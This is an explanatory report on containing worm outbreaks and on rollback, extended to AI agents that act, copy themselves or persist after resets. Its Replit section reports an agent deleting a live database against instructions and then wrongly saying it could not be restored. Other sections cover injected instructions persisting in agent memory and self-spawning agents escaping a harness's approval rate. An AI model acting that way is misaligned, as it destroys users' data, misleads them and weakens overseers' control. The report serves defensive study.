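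*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. That corresponds to a contact rate of about 0.08 a second, so address blocking would have had to isolate each infected machine within about 12 seconds. Content filtering would have allowed a little more than a minute. An average outbreak growing at that rate from one machine reaches 1% of 75,000 machines in about 80 seconds.

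Within an hour, many sites were filtering Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognize and used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that little else needed. By then the worm had already infected almost every machine it could, so the filters reduced congestion but did nothing to limit the number of infections.

A throttle would have changed these figures more than any plausible improvement in human response. If every vulnerable machine had been limited to contacting one new address a second, the time allowed for address blocking would have been 4,000 times longer, or more than 13 hours.

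### Isolating machines on weak suspicion

Only an automatic system can isolate a machine within 12 seconds, and a detector that reacts so quickly to an unfamiliar worm will also raise false alarms. If a person has to release each machine isolated by mistake, administrators may choose not to use the system. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposed isolating a machine whenever it looks suspicious and releasing it after a short fixed time, even if nobody has inspected it. Where possible, the system would block only the port with the suspicious traffic.

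Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which a connected machine sets off alarms, and T the time it spends in isolation after each alarm. The machine is connected for 1/λ on average, then isolated for T, and the cycle repeats. The share of its time that it spends isolated is therefore

T / (1/λ + T) = λT / (1 + λT)

Zou and colleagues considered a worm resembling Slammer. They assumed that the detector caught an infected machine after five seconds on average, a detection rate λ of 0.2 per second, and that each isolation lasted a time T of ten seconds. This made λT equal to 2, so infected machines spent two thirds of their time isolated. A healthy machine set off two false alarms a day and so lost 20 seconds, about 0.02% of its time.

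In an organization with 10,000 healthy machines, that means about 20,000 false positives a day, but only two or three machines are wrongly isolated at any moment. If each machine instead waited an hour for a person to release it, about 770 would be offline at a time, and staff would have to inspect more than 18,000 a day. Automatic release makes it practical to use a detector that would otherwise be far too inaccurate.

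However, the system also releases infected machines. With two thirds of them isolated at any moment, the worm spreads at about a third of its normal speed, as it would under a throttle with k = 3. Zou and colleagues' simulations, with 75,000 vulnerable machines and 4,000 probes a second, closely matched this prediction. Unless someone cleans the infected machines, the worm in this model eventually reaches every other vulnerable machine.

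The same detector could have stopped the worm if isolation had been permanent. In the simulation, the contact rate was about 0.07 a second, so a machine that stayed connected for five seconds would make only about 0.35 new copies. But the system releases the machine after ten seconds, and it can make about 0.35 more copies each time it is released. Permanent isolation would also cut off every healthy machine at its first false alarm, on average within half a day, so it would be usable only with a much better detector or very fast inspection.

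Temporary isolation can help end an outbreak if people clean infected machines in the meantime. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, it nearly tripled the number of vulnerable machines a worm would need to spread. However, they assumed that an infected machine was cleaned after an average of 100 seconds, which is far faster than people could manage. Even with cleaning that fast, by their figures each copy would have made about 2.5 others, down from about 7 without quarantine.

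A later design tries to keep the benefits of both kinds of isolation. *PWC*, by Jhi, Liu and colleagues, describes a program on each machine that blocks outgoing connections as soon as the machine contacts new addresses unusually fast. The program then checks for about a second whether the high rate continues, and lifts the block if it doesn't. If the rate stays high through 30 checks in a row, the program isolates the machine until an administrator deals with it. A healthy machine with a short burst of activity is therefore blocked for only about a second, while a worm that keeps scanning stays off the network.

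Jhi and colleagues reported that none of their uninfected machines reached the final stage. In their own tests, the program let fewer probes through than the virus throttle did and denied service for less total time. The program depends on a worm continuing to scan quickly, so a slow worm might never set off the first alarm.

### Combining rate limits with shared warnings

Networks can also react sooner by warning one another. In 2004, Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues at SRI International and the University of California, Davis, tested whether a rate limit would give such warnings time to arrive. Their paper, *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, simulated 100 small networks with ten vulnerable machines each. A gateway between each network and the rest of the system dropped a machine's outgoing connections once the machine had contacted ten addresses in one time step. Gateways also exchanged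 warnings, and each began to filter the worm's traffic once it had received enough of them. Requiring several warnings kept a single false alarm from shutting down a network's traffic.

Against a worm that tried 1,000 random addresses per time step, the warnings alone led the gateways to start filtering only after the worm had infected about 80% of the machines. The rate limit alone delayed the worm substantially but did not stop it. Together, the two measures kept the worm from gaining a significant foothold, because the slower spread gave the warnings time to take effect.

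Combining warnings with a rate limit did not help against every worm. Against a worm that tried 100 addresses per time step, warnings alone worked slightly better. Porras and colleagues explained that the gateways raised alarms when they detected infection attempts, and the limit left fewer attempts to detect. A worm that tried ten addresses per time step stayed within the limit, so the limit had no effect on it. The limit on its own was also nearly useless against worms that made 90% of their attempts within their own network, because those attempts never passed through a gateway.

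These results come from 600 simulation runs with no ordinary traffic and no missed infections. A follow-up, *Model Checking of Worm Quarantine and Counter-Quarantine under a Group Defense* (Briesemeister, Porras and Tiwari, 2005), used a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified system, to look for worms that could defeat the defense. The check covered every order in which a worm spreading at up to a fixed speed might infect the networks, including orders that researchers might not think to simulate.

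The defense could not guarantee quarantine. With most settings, a worm that planned its infections around the exchange of warnings could reach every network. The model checker did prove the weaker result that either every infected network would eventually be filtering or at least one network would remain uninfected.

In another setting, where filtering started after a single warning, the defense always saved at least one network. But one false alarm is then enough to block traffic, which requiring several warnings was meant to prevent. Briesemeister and colleagues suggested randomly changing the groups that share warnings so that a worm's author could not plan around them. They tested networks of at most nine gateways because larger ones took too long to check. The results therefore show that certain failures are possible but give little indication of how often they would occur.

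### Isolating customers with infected devices

The best field evidence on quarantine comes from internet providers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied customers of a medium-sized European provider whose devices were infected with Mirai, malware that spreads among internet-connected cameras, home routers and similar devices. They found that over 87% of Mirai infections worldwide were on home broadband networks, where providers are well placed to find the customer.

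The provider put an infected customer's whole connection in a "walled garden", a restricted network with access to only 41 domains, including sites for security tools, webmail and online banking. Customers who tried to visit any other site saw a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could leave by filling in a form about what they had done, but lost this option after two quarantines within 30 days. They could also ask the provider's staff to release them, or wait 30 days for automatic release.

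In a randomized experiment from November 2017 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues assigned customers to the walled garden, to an email with the same information, or to a control group that received no notice for 14 days. They also followed customers who had entered the walled garden in the preceding months, when the notice was more technical, and customers on two of the provider's other networks, where nobody received a notice. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if their sensors did not detect the infection again in the following 21 days.

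| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden, improved notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Control | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Walled garden, earlier notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Budget broadband brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The walled garden cleaned up more infections than no notice, and faster, while email made no detectable difference. The observed gap was 18 percentage points (92% versus 74%), but with only about 40 customers in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 33 points. The earlier group's 88% supports the finding, although those customers were not randomly assigned.

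Three quarters of the control group got rid of the infection without help, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. But a restarted device remains vulnerable, and in laboratory tests real devices caught Mirai again within minutes. Among the 97 customers in the earlier group, only five showed signs of a new infection over the next five months. Çetin and colleagues could not fully explain why reinfection was so much rarer than the laboratory tests suggested. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera.

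This quarantine was a slow way to contain a worm. The provider relied on a daily list of infected addresses, so a device could scan for many hours before the provider isolated it. The number of infected customers on the consumer network fell from about 150 a day to under 80 by the end of the experiment, but other causes may have contributed. The study is much stronger evidence that isolation gets people to clean their devices than that it stops an outbreak.

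Some customers also had to be quarantined more than once. In a separate study of a medium-sized provider, Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines for 1,208 customers over about seven months of 2017.

### Charney's proposal and Schneier's objections

In 2010, Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed extending this kind of quarantine to the whole internet. Internet providers would isolate infected computers, clean and update them, and then reconnect them. Charney compared these computers to people with a contagious disease, since they endanger others as well as their owners. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, summarized and criticized the plan in *Internet Quarantines*, on his blog Schneier on Security.

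Schneier agreed that public health was the right comparison and thought the proposal worth considering. Universities and companies had already used similar systems successfully on their own networks. But he argued that a quarantine works only if it does more good than harm, infections are easy to recognize, the separation is effective, and few machines need isolating. Charney acknowledged that his plan would not work against malware that security products could not yet detect.

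A reader whose comment Schneier added to the essay wrote that an infected machine must be isolated before it has infected an average of one other machine. This is the βT < 1 limit. The reader also warned that worm authors would respond to quarantine by making worms faster.

Schneier also expected malware authors to look for ways to break out of quarantine. Existing quarantines worked partly because there were too few of them for malware authors to bother with, and because ordinary users found it easier to update their computers than to get around the block. An internet-wide system would give skilled attackers a reason to try. He thought quarantines that providers enforced based on a computer's behavior would still be somewhat effective.

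He also objected that the internet, unlike a company network, has no owner to decide which machines to isolate, so someone would have to set the rules and hear appeals. Software companies might want to cut off unlicensed copies of their products, and the film and music industries might want to cut off people who share files. Isolation could also endanger someone whose only telephone or medical device depends on the internet connection.

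The Mirai trial showed that one provider can isolate its own customers without a worldwide authority. A short list of permitted sites and an easy way out make a mistaken quarantine less harmful. A customer who can leave by filling in a form does not need a formal appeal, at least the first time. But access to webmail and banking does not help someone who needs to make an emergency call, and the provider never isolated its business customers. The trial also did not test Schneier's prediction about evasion, because one provider's quarantine gives malware authors little reason to adapt.

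Providers also have only a weak incentive to quarantine an infected camera, because they would bear the cost of isolating it and answering the customer's calls, while the camera mostly harms other people. Çetin and colleagues thought this would make the walled garden hard to extend, even though it worked.

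## What can rollback undo, on a machine and after an AI agent has acted?

Quarantine limits how far a worm spreads but doesn't repair the damage to an infected machine. The simplest repair is to restore the machine from a snapshot, a copy of its disk from before the infection. Restoring replaces everything on the disk, so the administrator doesn't need to know what the worm changed, but the machine also loses all legitimate work done since the snapshot. An organization that discovers an intrusion after two weeks must either give up two weeks of work or search through it by hand for files that are safe to keep.

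The old snapshot also contains the flaw that let the worm in. Adding restoration to the growth equation shows how much this matters. Suppose administrators restore infected machines at a rate γ (gamma) per hour, so that a machine stays infected for 1/γ hours on average, but nobody patches anything:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

The infection stops growing when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at

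i = 1 − γ/β

Staniford and colleagues measured a growth rate β of 1.8 an hour for Code Red. If a machine waits eight hours for restoration, γ is 0.125, and the infection settles at about 93% of all vulnerable machines, however long the administrators keep working. To end the outbreak by restoration alone, they would have to restore each machine within 1/β, or about 33 minutes, which is also the limit for address blocking. If they patch each machine before reconnecting it, it cannot catch the worm again, and the outbreak eventually ends even if they work slowly.

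The safest order is therefore to isolate the machine, replace credentials, restore the snapshot, and patch the machine before reconnecting it. Administrators isolate the machine first because the worm could otherwise reinfect it during the repair. They use a clean machine to replace any passwords and keys that the worm could have read, since a patch does not stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

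However, restoring a snapshot can bring back old credentials. If the snapshot includes a password database, someone has to replace the old passwords again. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper about restoring AI agents, mentions a reported case in which single-use tokens reappeared in HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, after someone restored a snapshot.

### Maersk's recovery from NotPetya

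NotPetya was a destructive worm that began spreading on June 27, 2017, through the automatic updates of a Ukrainian accounting program. Within each organization, it moved between Windows machines by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had patched in March and by using passwords it found on infected machines. The stolen passwords also got it into patched machines. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no practical way to decrypt their disks, even if they paid.

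Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) describes the recovery of one victim, the Danish shipping company Maersk. Maersk's staff needed more than two hours to disconnect its global network, far longer than the worm needed to spread. They had backups of most individual servers, three to seven days old, but none of the domain controllers, the servers that store user accounts and control who can log in to what. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which continually copied their data to one another, and it had relied on that copying instead of backing them up.

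NotPetya destroyed all of Maersk's domain controllers except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The Ghana office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew the disk to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to England. In January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million.

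The 150 domain controllers protected Maersk against the failure of any one of them, but not against a worm that could infect them all. Junqueira, Bhagwan and colleagues had described this problem fourteen years earlier in *The Phoenix Recovery System* (2003). A backup system that stores copies on arbitrary machines can guarantee that one survives only by making more copies than the worm has victims, which for Code Red would have meant over 340,000. Junqueira and colleagues proposed storing copies on machines with different software, so that a worm exploiting one flaw could not destroy them all. In a simulation of 1,000 machines that differed in eight characteristics, one copy on a well-chosen second machine was usually enough.

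They assumed that a worm exploits only one shared characteristic at a time. NotPetya violated that assumption because it could use a stolen password on machines that didn't have the flaw. The controller in Ghana survived because it was offline, which protects a copy no matter how the worm spreads.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Other researchers looked for a way to restore a system without losing the work done since the snapshot. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server that could do this in three steps:

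1. **Rewind.** The operator returns the whole system, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the problem.
2. **Repair.** The operator fixes the cause, for example by installing a patch or correcting a spam filter.
3. **Replay.** The repaired system repeats what its users did after the snapshot.

A program between the server and its users makes the replay possible by recording requests such as "deliver this message" or "delete that one" before they reach the server. The record contains what each user asked for, not what the server did, so a fault in the server cannot corrupt it. If a badly configured filter discards a message on Tuesday, replaying the delivery on Thursday with a corrected filter puts the message in the inbox.

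Replay can contradict what people have already seen. For example, a message that someone read on Wednesday may disappear because the new filter removes it. The system compares the new results with a record of the old ones and leaves a note in the user's mailbox explaining any important difference. Users may also have acted on the old results. If someone deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

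Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic from 10,000 users. Recording requests added 62 to 484 milliseconds to a typical session, and a 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of records. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because they wanted operators to be able to undo the undo. Without that option, the storage system could restore a snapshot in eight seconds. The replay ran 1.3 times as fast as requests had originally arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic took about 23 minutes to repeat. These tests measured only speed and storage, and Brown and Patterson left it to a later study to test whether real operators would recover better.

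The method works well for email because users can make only a small number of well-defined requests. On an ordinary computer, people run all kinds of programs that read and change one another's files. An intruder can also bypass the recorded requests, for example by logging in to the server directly.

### Tracing an intruder's changes

Two later systems, Taser and Retro, extended selective undo to ordinary computers. Both record which programs read and write which files and use that record to work out what an intrusion could have affected.

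*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes Taser, which starts from something an administrator knows to be malicious, such as a network connection. It marks the program that accepted the connection as tainted. The taint then passes to any program a tainted program starts, any file it writes, and any program that reads such a file. Taser restores the tainted files from a snapshot, reapplies the legitimate changes to them, and leaves all other files as they are.

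A simplified version of an example from the Retro paper shows where this becomes difficult. Suppose a 9:00 snapshot includes a password file with accounts for the administrator and Bob. Three things happen later that day:

- At 10:00, an intruder called Eve adds an account for herself.
- At 11:00, the administrator adds an account for Alice, using a program that reads the password file and writes it back with one more line.
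- At 12:00, Alice logs in and writes a report. The login program reads the password file to check her password.

The administrator discovers Eve that evening. Restoring the 9:00 snapshot would remove Eve's account, but also Alice's account and report. Taser's strictest setting would do little better, because Eve's change taints the password file, which taints both the program that added Alice's account and the program that logged her in. Those programs in turn taint her report.

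Taser also has more lenient settings, which ignore certain kinds of contact between programs and files. These settings preserve more legitimate work but can miss part of an attack.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system that tests whether Eve's change affected what happened later. Retro returns the password file to its 9:00 state, leaves out Eve's change, and runs the administrator's program again. The file now contains accounts for the administrator, Bob and Alice, but not Eve. Retro then checks Alice's login. If the login program used only Alice's line, and that line is the same as before, Retro doesn't need to repeat the login or anything that followed, so Alice keeps her report.

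Kim and colleagues tried Retro on ten scenarios: two real attacks, two they designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. Retro repaired six of the ten without any help. In two others, a user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, a user had to redo some work by hand. Kim and colleagues report that Taser wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files, whereas Retro handled all the attacks in the Taser paper without a false positive or a miss.

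That comparison comes from Retro's own developers, but Taser's developers also acknowledged limits. They wrote in *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* that Taser worked well when an attack took place in a single session and made few changes. Attacks often span several sessions, which are hard to connect.

Retro's precision requires a detailed log. Recording slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. For extreme workloads, such as compiling the Linux kernel repeatedly, the slowdown was 89% to 127% and the logs grew by 100 to 150 GB a day. A 2 TB disk could hold more than a year of logs for the website, but only two to three weeks for the kernel compilation. Once Retro deletes the log of an intrusion to free space, it can no longer undo that intrusion directly. It also relies on the intruder not having tampered with the logs or the core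 of the operating system.

### Output commit

Retro can remove a spam program that an attacker installed, but it cannot recall spam the program has already sent. Restoring an infected machine also does not remove the worm copies that the machine has already sent to others.

Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. A system cannot take back a message once it has left, so before sending it, the system has to make sure it will never need to return to a state from before the message was sent. Suppose a cash machine pays out $100 and the bank's computer then crashes. If the bank restores its records from before the withdrawal, the customer has both the cash and the original balance. The bank therefore has to store a permanent record of the withdrawal before the machine releases the money. Brown and Patterson noted that log-based recovery systems do not allow a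 rollback past the point where information has left the system.

Delaying output makes it possible to undo more. The "undo send" button in an email program works by waiting a few seconds before sending the message. When Brown and Patterson's server could not deliver a message, it immediately told the sender that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying, but it usually waited four hours before sending the final rejection. If the operator had caused the failure with a configuration mistake, the operator could use that time to correct it and deliver the message normally.

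A longer delay gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it also makes the system less useful. Four hours is acceptable for a rejection notice but too long for a chat message or a payment in a shop.

### Compensation and sagas

If an action has already taken effect outside the system, the remaining option is compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave this a formal structure in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about database operations that take hours or days. A database normally makes an operation reversible by locking the data until the whole operation has finished, but nobody else can use the data in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed dividing a long operation into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect at once, and writing a compensating action Cᵢ for each step that might need reversing. They called such a sequence a saga. It ends in one of two ways. Either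 every step succeeds,

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or the system stops after some step j and compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose a travel agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no rental car is available. The saga cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer no longer has any bookings, but the airline may keep a fee, and someone else may have failed to get the last seat while it was booked and bought a ticket elsewhere. Garcia-Molina and Salem wrote that compensation reverses the meaning of a step but does not necessarily restore the database to its earlier state. They also recognized that a compensating action can itself fail, and that a person may then have to step in.

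Compensation can work on a large scale if some authority can impose it. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, exchanges canceled trades made at prices far from those just before the crash. No comparable authority exists for a leaked password or a private document. Revoking a leaked key makes it useless from then on but does not reverse what an attacker already did with it, and people who have read a private document still know what it says.

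### The early case for undo in AI agents

An AI agent's actions range from changing a file, which is easy to reverse, to sending an email, which is not. In *GoEX* (2024), Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to check it in advance, especially when checking means reading unfamiliar code. An agent could therefore act first and let the user approve or reject the result, as long as the system had both undo and damage confinement. Damage confinement means limiting in advance how much harm an action could do, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it.

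Their prototype kept earlier versions of files, and it could leave a database change unconfirmed until the user had seen the result. For web services, it used a language model to write a second request that would reverse the first. This last method is the least reliable, because the model can also make mistakes.

Anthropic found that its testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Judging results might help, because a user who overlooks a risky command in an approval prompt may still notice that half the files are missing. But a bad result can also look fine, and the safety of GoEX's approach depends on how well its undo works.

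### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs applications. He reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, even though he had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

According to the agent's replies, a rollback could not restore the database, so the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the service would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

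Nothing in the software enforced Lemkin's instruction, so it was not an approval check, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Masad's separation of the databases confines damage, because an agent that can reach only a development copy cannot delete the live data.

The recovery succeeded because a usable copy survived the deletion. A backup that the agent can delete along with the original offers little protection. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns that agents with access to an organization's recovery systems could damage the backups too, and recommends protecting recovery systems from agents. The false statement about the rollback could also have done lasting harm if Lemkin had believed it and given up on recovery.

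### Restoring an agent's files and its remote actions

By 2026, many agent systems could save checkpoints, but what they saved varied greatly. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 of these systems. Some, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, save the conversation, the agent's progress and its pending tasks, but not the files or running programs in the agent's workspace. Restoring such a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point in its work but doesn't undo its changes to the files.

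*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares other rollback designs. Podman, E2B and DeltaBox can restore the files and running programs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's commands, but cannot reverse changes the agent made to outside services. SagaLLM, LogAct and Cordon handle some outside effects by taking corrective actions or delaying an action's final confirmation, but cannot restore running programs. If an agent corrects a customer database and writes a report about it, rollback could leave the database changed and the report gone, or the reverse.

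Planarian tries to restore both together. For local files and programs, it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. For outside services, it passes each request through a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and the service and prepares a compensating action. Guo and colleagues built a proxy for databases, which handles a change in three steps:

1. It saves the rows that the request is about to change or delete.
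2. It carries out the request.
3. It records which rows the request affected.

The database carries out all three steps or none of them. Suppose an agent lowers a product's price from $20 to $2 and then adds a new product. To roll back, Planarian deletes the new product, writes the old price back, and then restores the local files. It reverses the most recent change first, as a saga does.

Planarian's proxy works as an approval check on whether an action can be reversed. It rejects any request it cannot compensate for, before the request reaches the service. This makes rollback more dependable, but it also prevents the agent from doing many useful things through the proxy, such as sending an email.

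The method also works only if nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague has since set the price to $25, restoring the saved $20 would erase that change. *ACRFence* reports a related problem among users of the coding tool Cursor, where an undo also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, Planarian added 1% to 3% to the time agents needed for system and database administration. This overhead is small compared with Retro's, partly because agents spend much of their time waiting for the language model, and Planarian can take snapshots during the wait. It took snapshots ten times as fast as a system that saved everything each time. An agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high when it could retry from saved points. This shows that retrying is useful in a game with many chances to fail, but it is weak evidence about how well Planarian would reverse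 a harmful action in a real company.

### Repeated actions after a restore

Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. *ACRFence* describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of it and pays again. Banks normally detect repeated payments by their reference numbers. An ordinary program would send the same number again, but a language model may generate a different one, and the bank then treats the second payment as new. Someone who can trigger the crash could cause a double payment deliberately.

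None of the 12 major agent frameworks surveyed in *ACRFence* guaranteed that each tool call would take effect exactly once. The reported problems included repeated function calls in OpenAI's agent software and, in Claude Code, an action that ran again after the user had approved it. The Claude Code problem also undermines the approval check, because the user had agreed to the action only once.

A harness, the ordinary software around the model, can prevent many such repeats by keeping a record of completed actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, it would look up the earlier payment and give the agent the stored result instead of contacting the bank. This works only if the harness can match the new request to the earlier payment, which is harder when the model words the request differently.

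### What a restored agent should remember

If an agent has merely chosen a bad plan, keeping a record of the failure helps the agent avoid repeating it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together but keeps information about earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool to request a rollback if they state a reason, and returns them to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. Planarian also keeps the agent's existing context and adds a description of what it has restored.

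The same memory is dangerous if the agent went wrong because it read a malicious instruction. Restoring the files but keeping the full conversation leaves the instruction where the agent can follow it again. The agent may also never request a rollback, so a user or the harness has to be able to start one.

According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback must remove the instruction from both the conversation and the saved session history, and reverse any unconfirmed changes to the agent's long-term memory. Traces may also remain on the server that runs the model, which often stores intermediate calculations for text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to repeat them. The paper cites an experiment in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the discarded text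 was no longer part of the request. According to the paper, the problem is likely mainly on servers that keep a session open across the rollback, so the 25 cases show that the effect is real but not how common it is in ordinary use.

An old checkpoint may contain the malicious instruction. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical attack in which an instruction lies unused in an agent's shared memory for months until a later message activates it. Restoring last week's memory would then restore the instruction too. He found no public record of a complete attack like this, although researchers had demonstrated its parts separately. The same problem arises when an intruder entered a machine long before anyone noticed. A snapshot is clean only if it dates from before the intrusion, so someone has to work out when the intrusion happened.

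### Which effects survive when an agent's context is cleared

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, tried to count the ways an agent's actions outlast a reset of its context, the text the model works from. He had a commercial coding agent list all the tools available to it in one session. The agent listed 143 and sorted their possible effects into ten kinds. Four kinds would not survive a full reset: running a process, reaching the network, reading secrets, and writing a file in the agent's temporary workspace. The other six would, and 66 of the 143 tools could produce at least one of them.

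The table lists those six with a plausible remedy for each.

| Effect that survives a reset | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Committing changes to a code repository | Reverse the commit | Copies or programs that others made from it |
| Changing an outside service | A compensating action, if one exists | Anything others did in the meantime |
| Publishing something | Withdraw it | Copies that people have downloaded |
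| Sending a message to a person | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of the message |
| Scheduling a future run of the agent | Cancel it | Nothing, if canceled in time |
| Starting another agent | Stop that agent | Whatever it has already done |

Takashita also reports that taking away the agent's network tools would remove none of the six. This result depends heavily on how the agent sorted its tools. It counted tools for messaging, publishing and changing outside services separately from tools for "reaching the network", although all of them normally use a network. Cutting the actual network connection would probably block several of the six. But an agent can still leave a scheduled task or a change to a repository without using any tool labeled as a network tool.

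The inventory has other limits, most of which Takashita states himself. It covers one session with one product, and the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions. Takashita did not run a reset to check what remained. The inventory also leaves out the permission checks that might have blocked some of the tools. An effect that leaves no trace in storage can still be irreversible. The inventory lists reading a secret among the effects that a reset removes, but clearing the agent's context does not undo the disclosure if the agent has already passed the secret on.

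Scheduled runs and spawned agents are easy to cancel or stop, but a defender has to do so before starting the rollback. A spawned agent that is still running can repeat a change as soon as someone reverses it, just as a worm can reinfect a machine that an administrator restores without isolating it.

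## When does refusing some copies stop the spread, and when is a total budget needed?

An approval check on copying can end an outbreak without refusing every copy, as long as it refuses enough to bring the reproduction number (the average number of new copies each copy makes) down to 1 or below. How many it must refuse depends on how often each copy tries to copy itself and on whether the check decides each request separately. A total budget caps the number of copies or actions over a whole lifetime, regardless of either factor.

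### When a family of copies dies out

The usual model is the branching process, which Henry Watson and Francis Galton used in the 1870s to work out when a family name dies out. Suppose each copy makes b attempts to start another copy, and the check approves each attempt with probability p, whatever it decided about the others. The average number of new copies per copy is then

m = bp

If m is at most 1, the family of copies is certain to die out, unless each copy makes exactly one attempt and always succeeds (b = 1, p = 1), in which case the chain continues forever. If m is above 1, the family may still die out by chance in its first few generations.

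Let q be the probability that a family starting from one copy eventually dies out. An attempt can leave no lasting descendants in two ways. Either the check refuses it, with probability 1 − p, or the check approves it and the new copy's own family later dies out, with probability pq. The whole family dies out only if all b attempts end in one of these two ways, so

q = (1 − p + pq)^b

Take two attempts per copy and an approval rate of 55%, which makes m equal to 1.1. The equation becomes

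q = (0.45 + 0.55q)²

or, multiplied out,

0.3025q² − 0.505q + 0.2025 = 0

Its solutions are q = 1 and q = 0.2025/0.3025, or about 0.67. Calculating generation by generation shows that the smaller one is correct. The chance that the first copy has no offspring is 0.45², or about 0.20. Substituting 0.20 for q on the right-hand side gives the chance that the family ends within two generations, about 0.32, and repeating the step gives about 0.39 for three. These numbers rise toward 0.67 but never pass it. The family therefore survives with a probability of about 33%, even though the check refuses 45% of requests.

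With an approval rate of 45%, m is 0.9 and the equation's only solution between 0 and 1 is 1, so the family always dies out, though it may grow fairly large first. Below the threshold, a family has an average of 1/(1 − m) members, including the first copy. This average is 2 at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99.

A spread that is dying out may also take a long time to end. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models harmful content spreading among coding agents that modify themselves, uses the standard result that the chance of any copies remaining after t generations is at most the starting number times mᵗ, where m is the average number of new copies each copy makes. With 100 starting copies and m = 0.9, this bound does not fall below 1% until the 88th generation. The result assumes that all copies behave alike and that nobody introduces new ones from outside. *EVOMAL* also notes that five rounds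 can be too few to show whether a spread is dying out or taking over.

### Takashita's simulation

Takashita applied this model to an AI agent that can start other agents with the same tools. He treated p as the rate at which the agent's harness approves requests to spawn, which puts the threshold at

p = 1/b

If each agent tries to copy itself twice, a family of agents stays contained if the harness approves at most half of the attempts. If each agent tries eight times, the harness can approve at most one in eight. Takashita simulated families on both sides of this threshold and counted a family as escaped if it reached 100,000 agents.

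| Attempts per agent (b) | Approval rate (p) | m | Escaped in simulation | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.1 | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 1.1 | 22.8% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 11.3% | 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 13.8% | 1.1 | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 3.0 | 97.4% | 97.4% |

The simulation confirms long-known algebra, and Takashita acknowledges that it adds nothing to the theory. At exactly m = 1, he predicts 1% to 2% where the correct figure is zero, probably because he stopped the iterative calculation after about 200 steps. The paper is a preprint by a single independent author. Its contribution is to point out that a harness setting plays the same role as a critical number in epidemiology, so an operator who approves only the requests that seem reasonable has chosen a value of p without measuring it.

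Takashita concludes that refusals are unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first claim is misleading, since an agent that makes eight attempts is below the threshold only because the harness refuses most of them. It is true that no single refusal matters much, but further refusals still help below the threshold. Lowering m from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the average family from ten agents to two.

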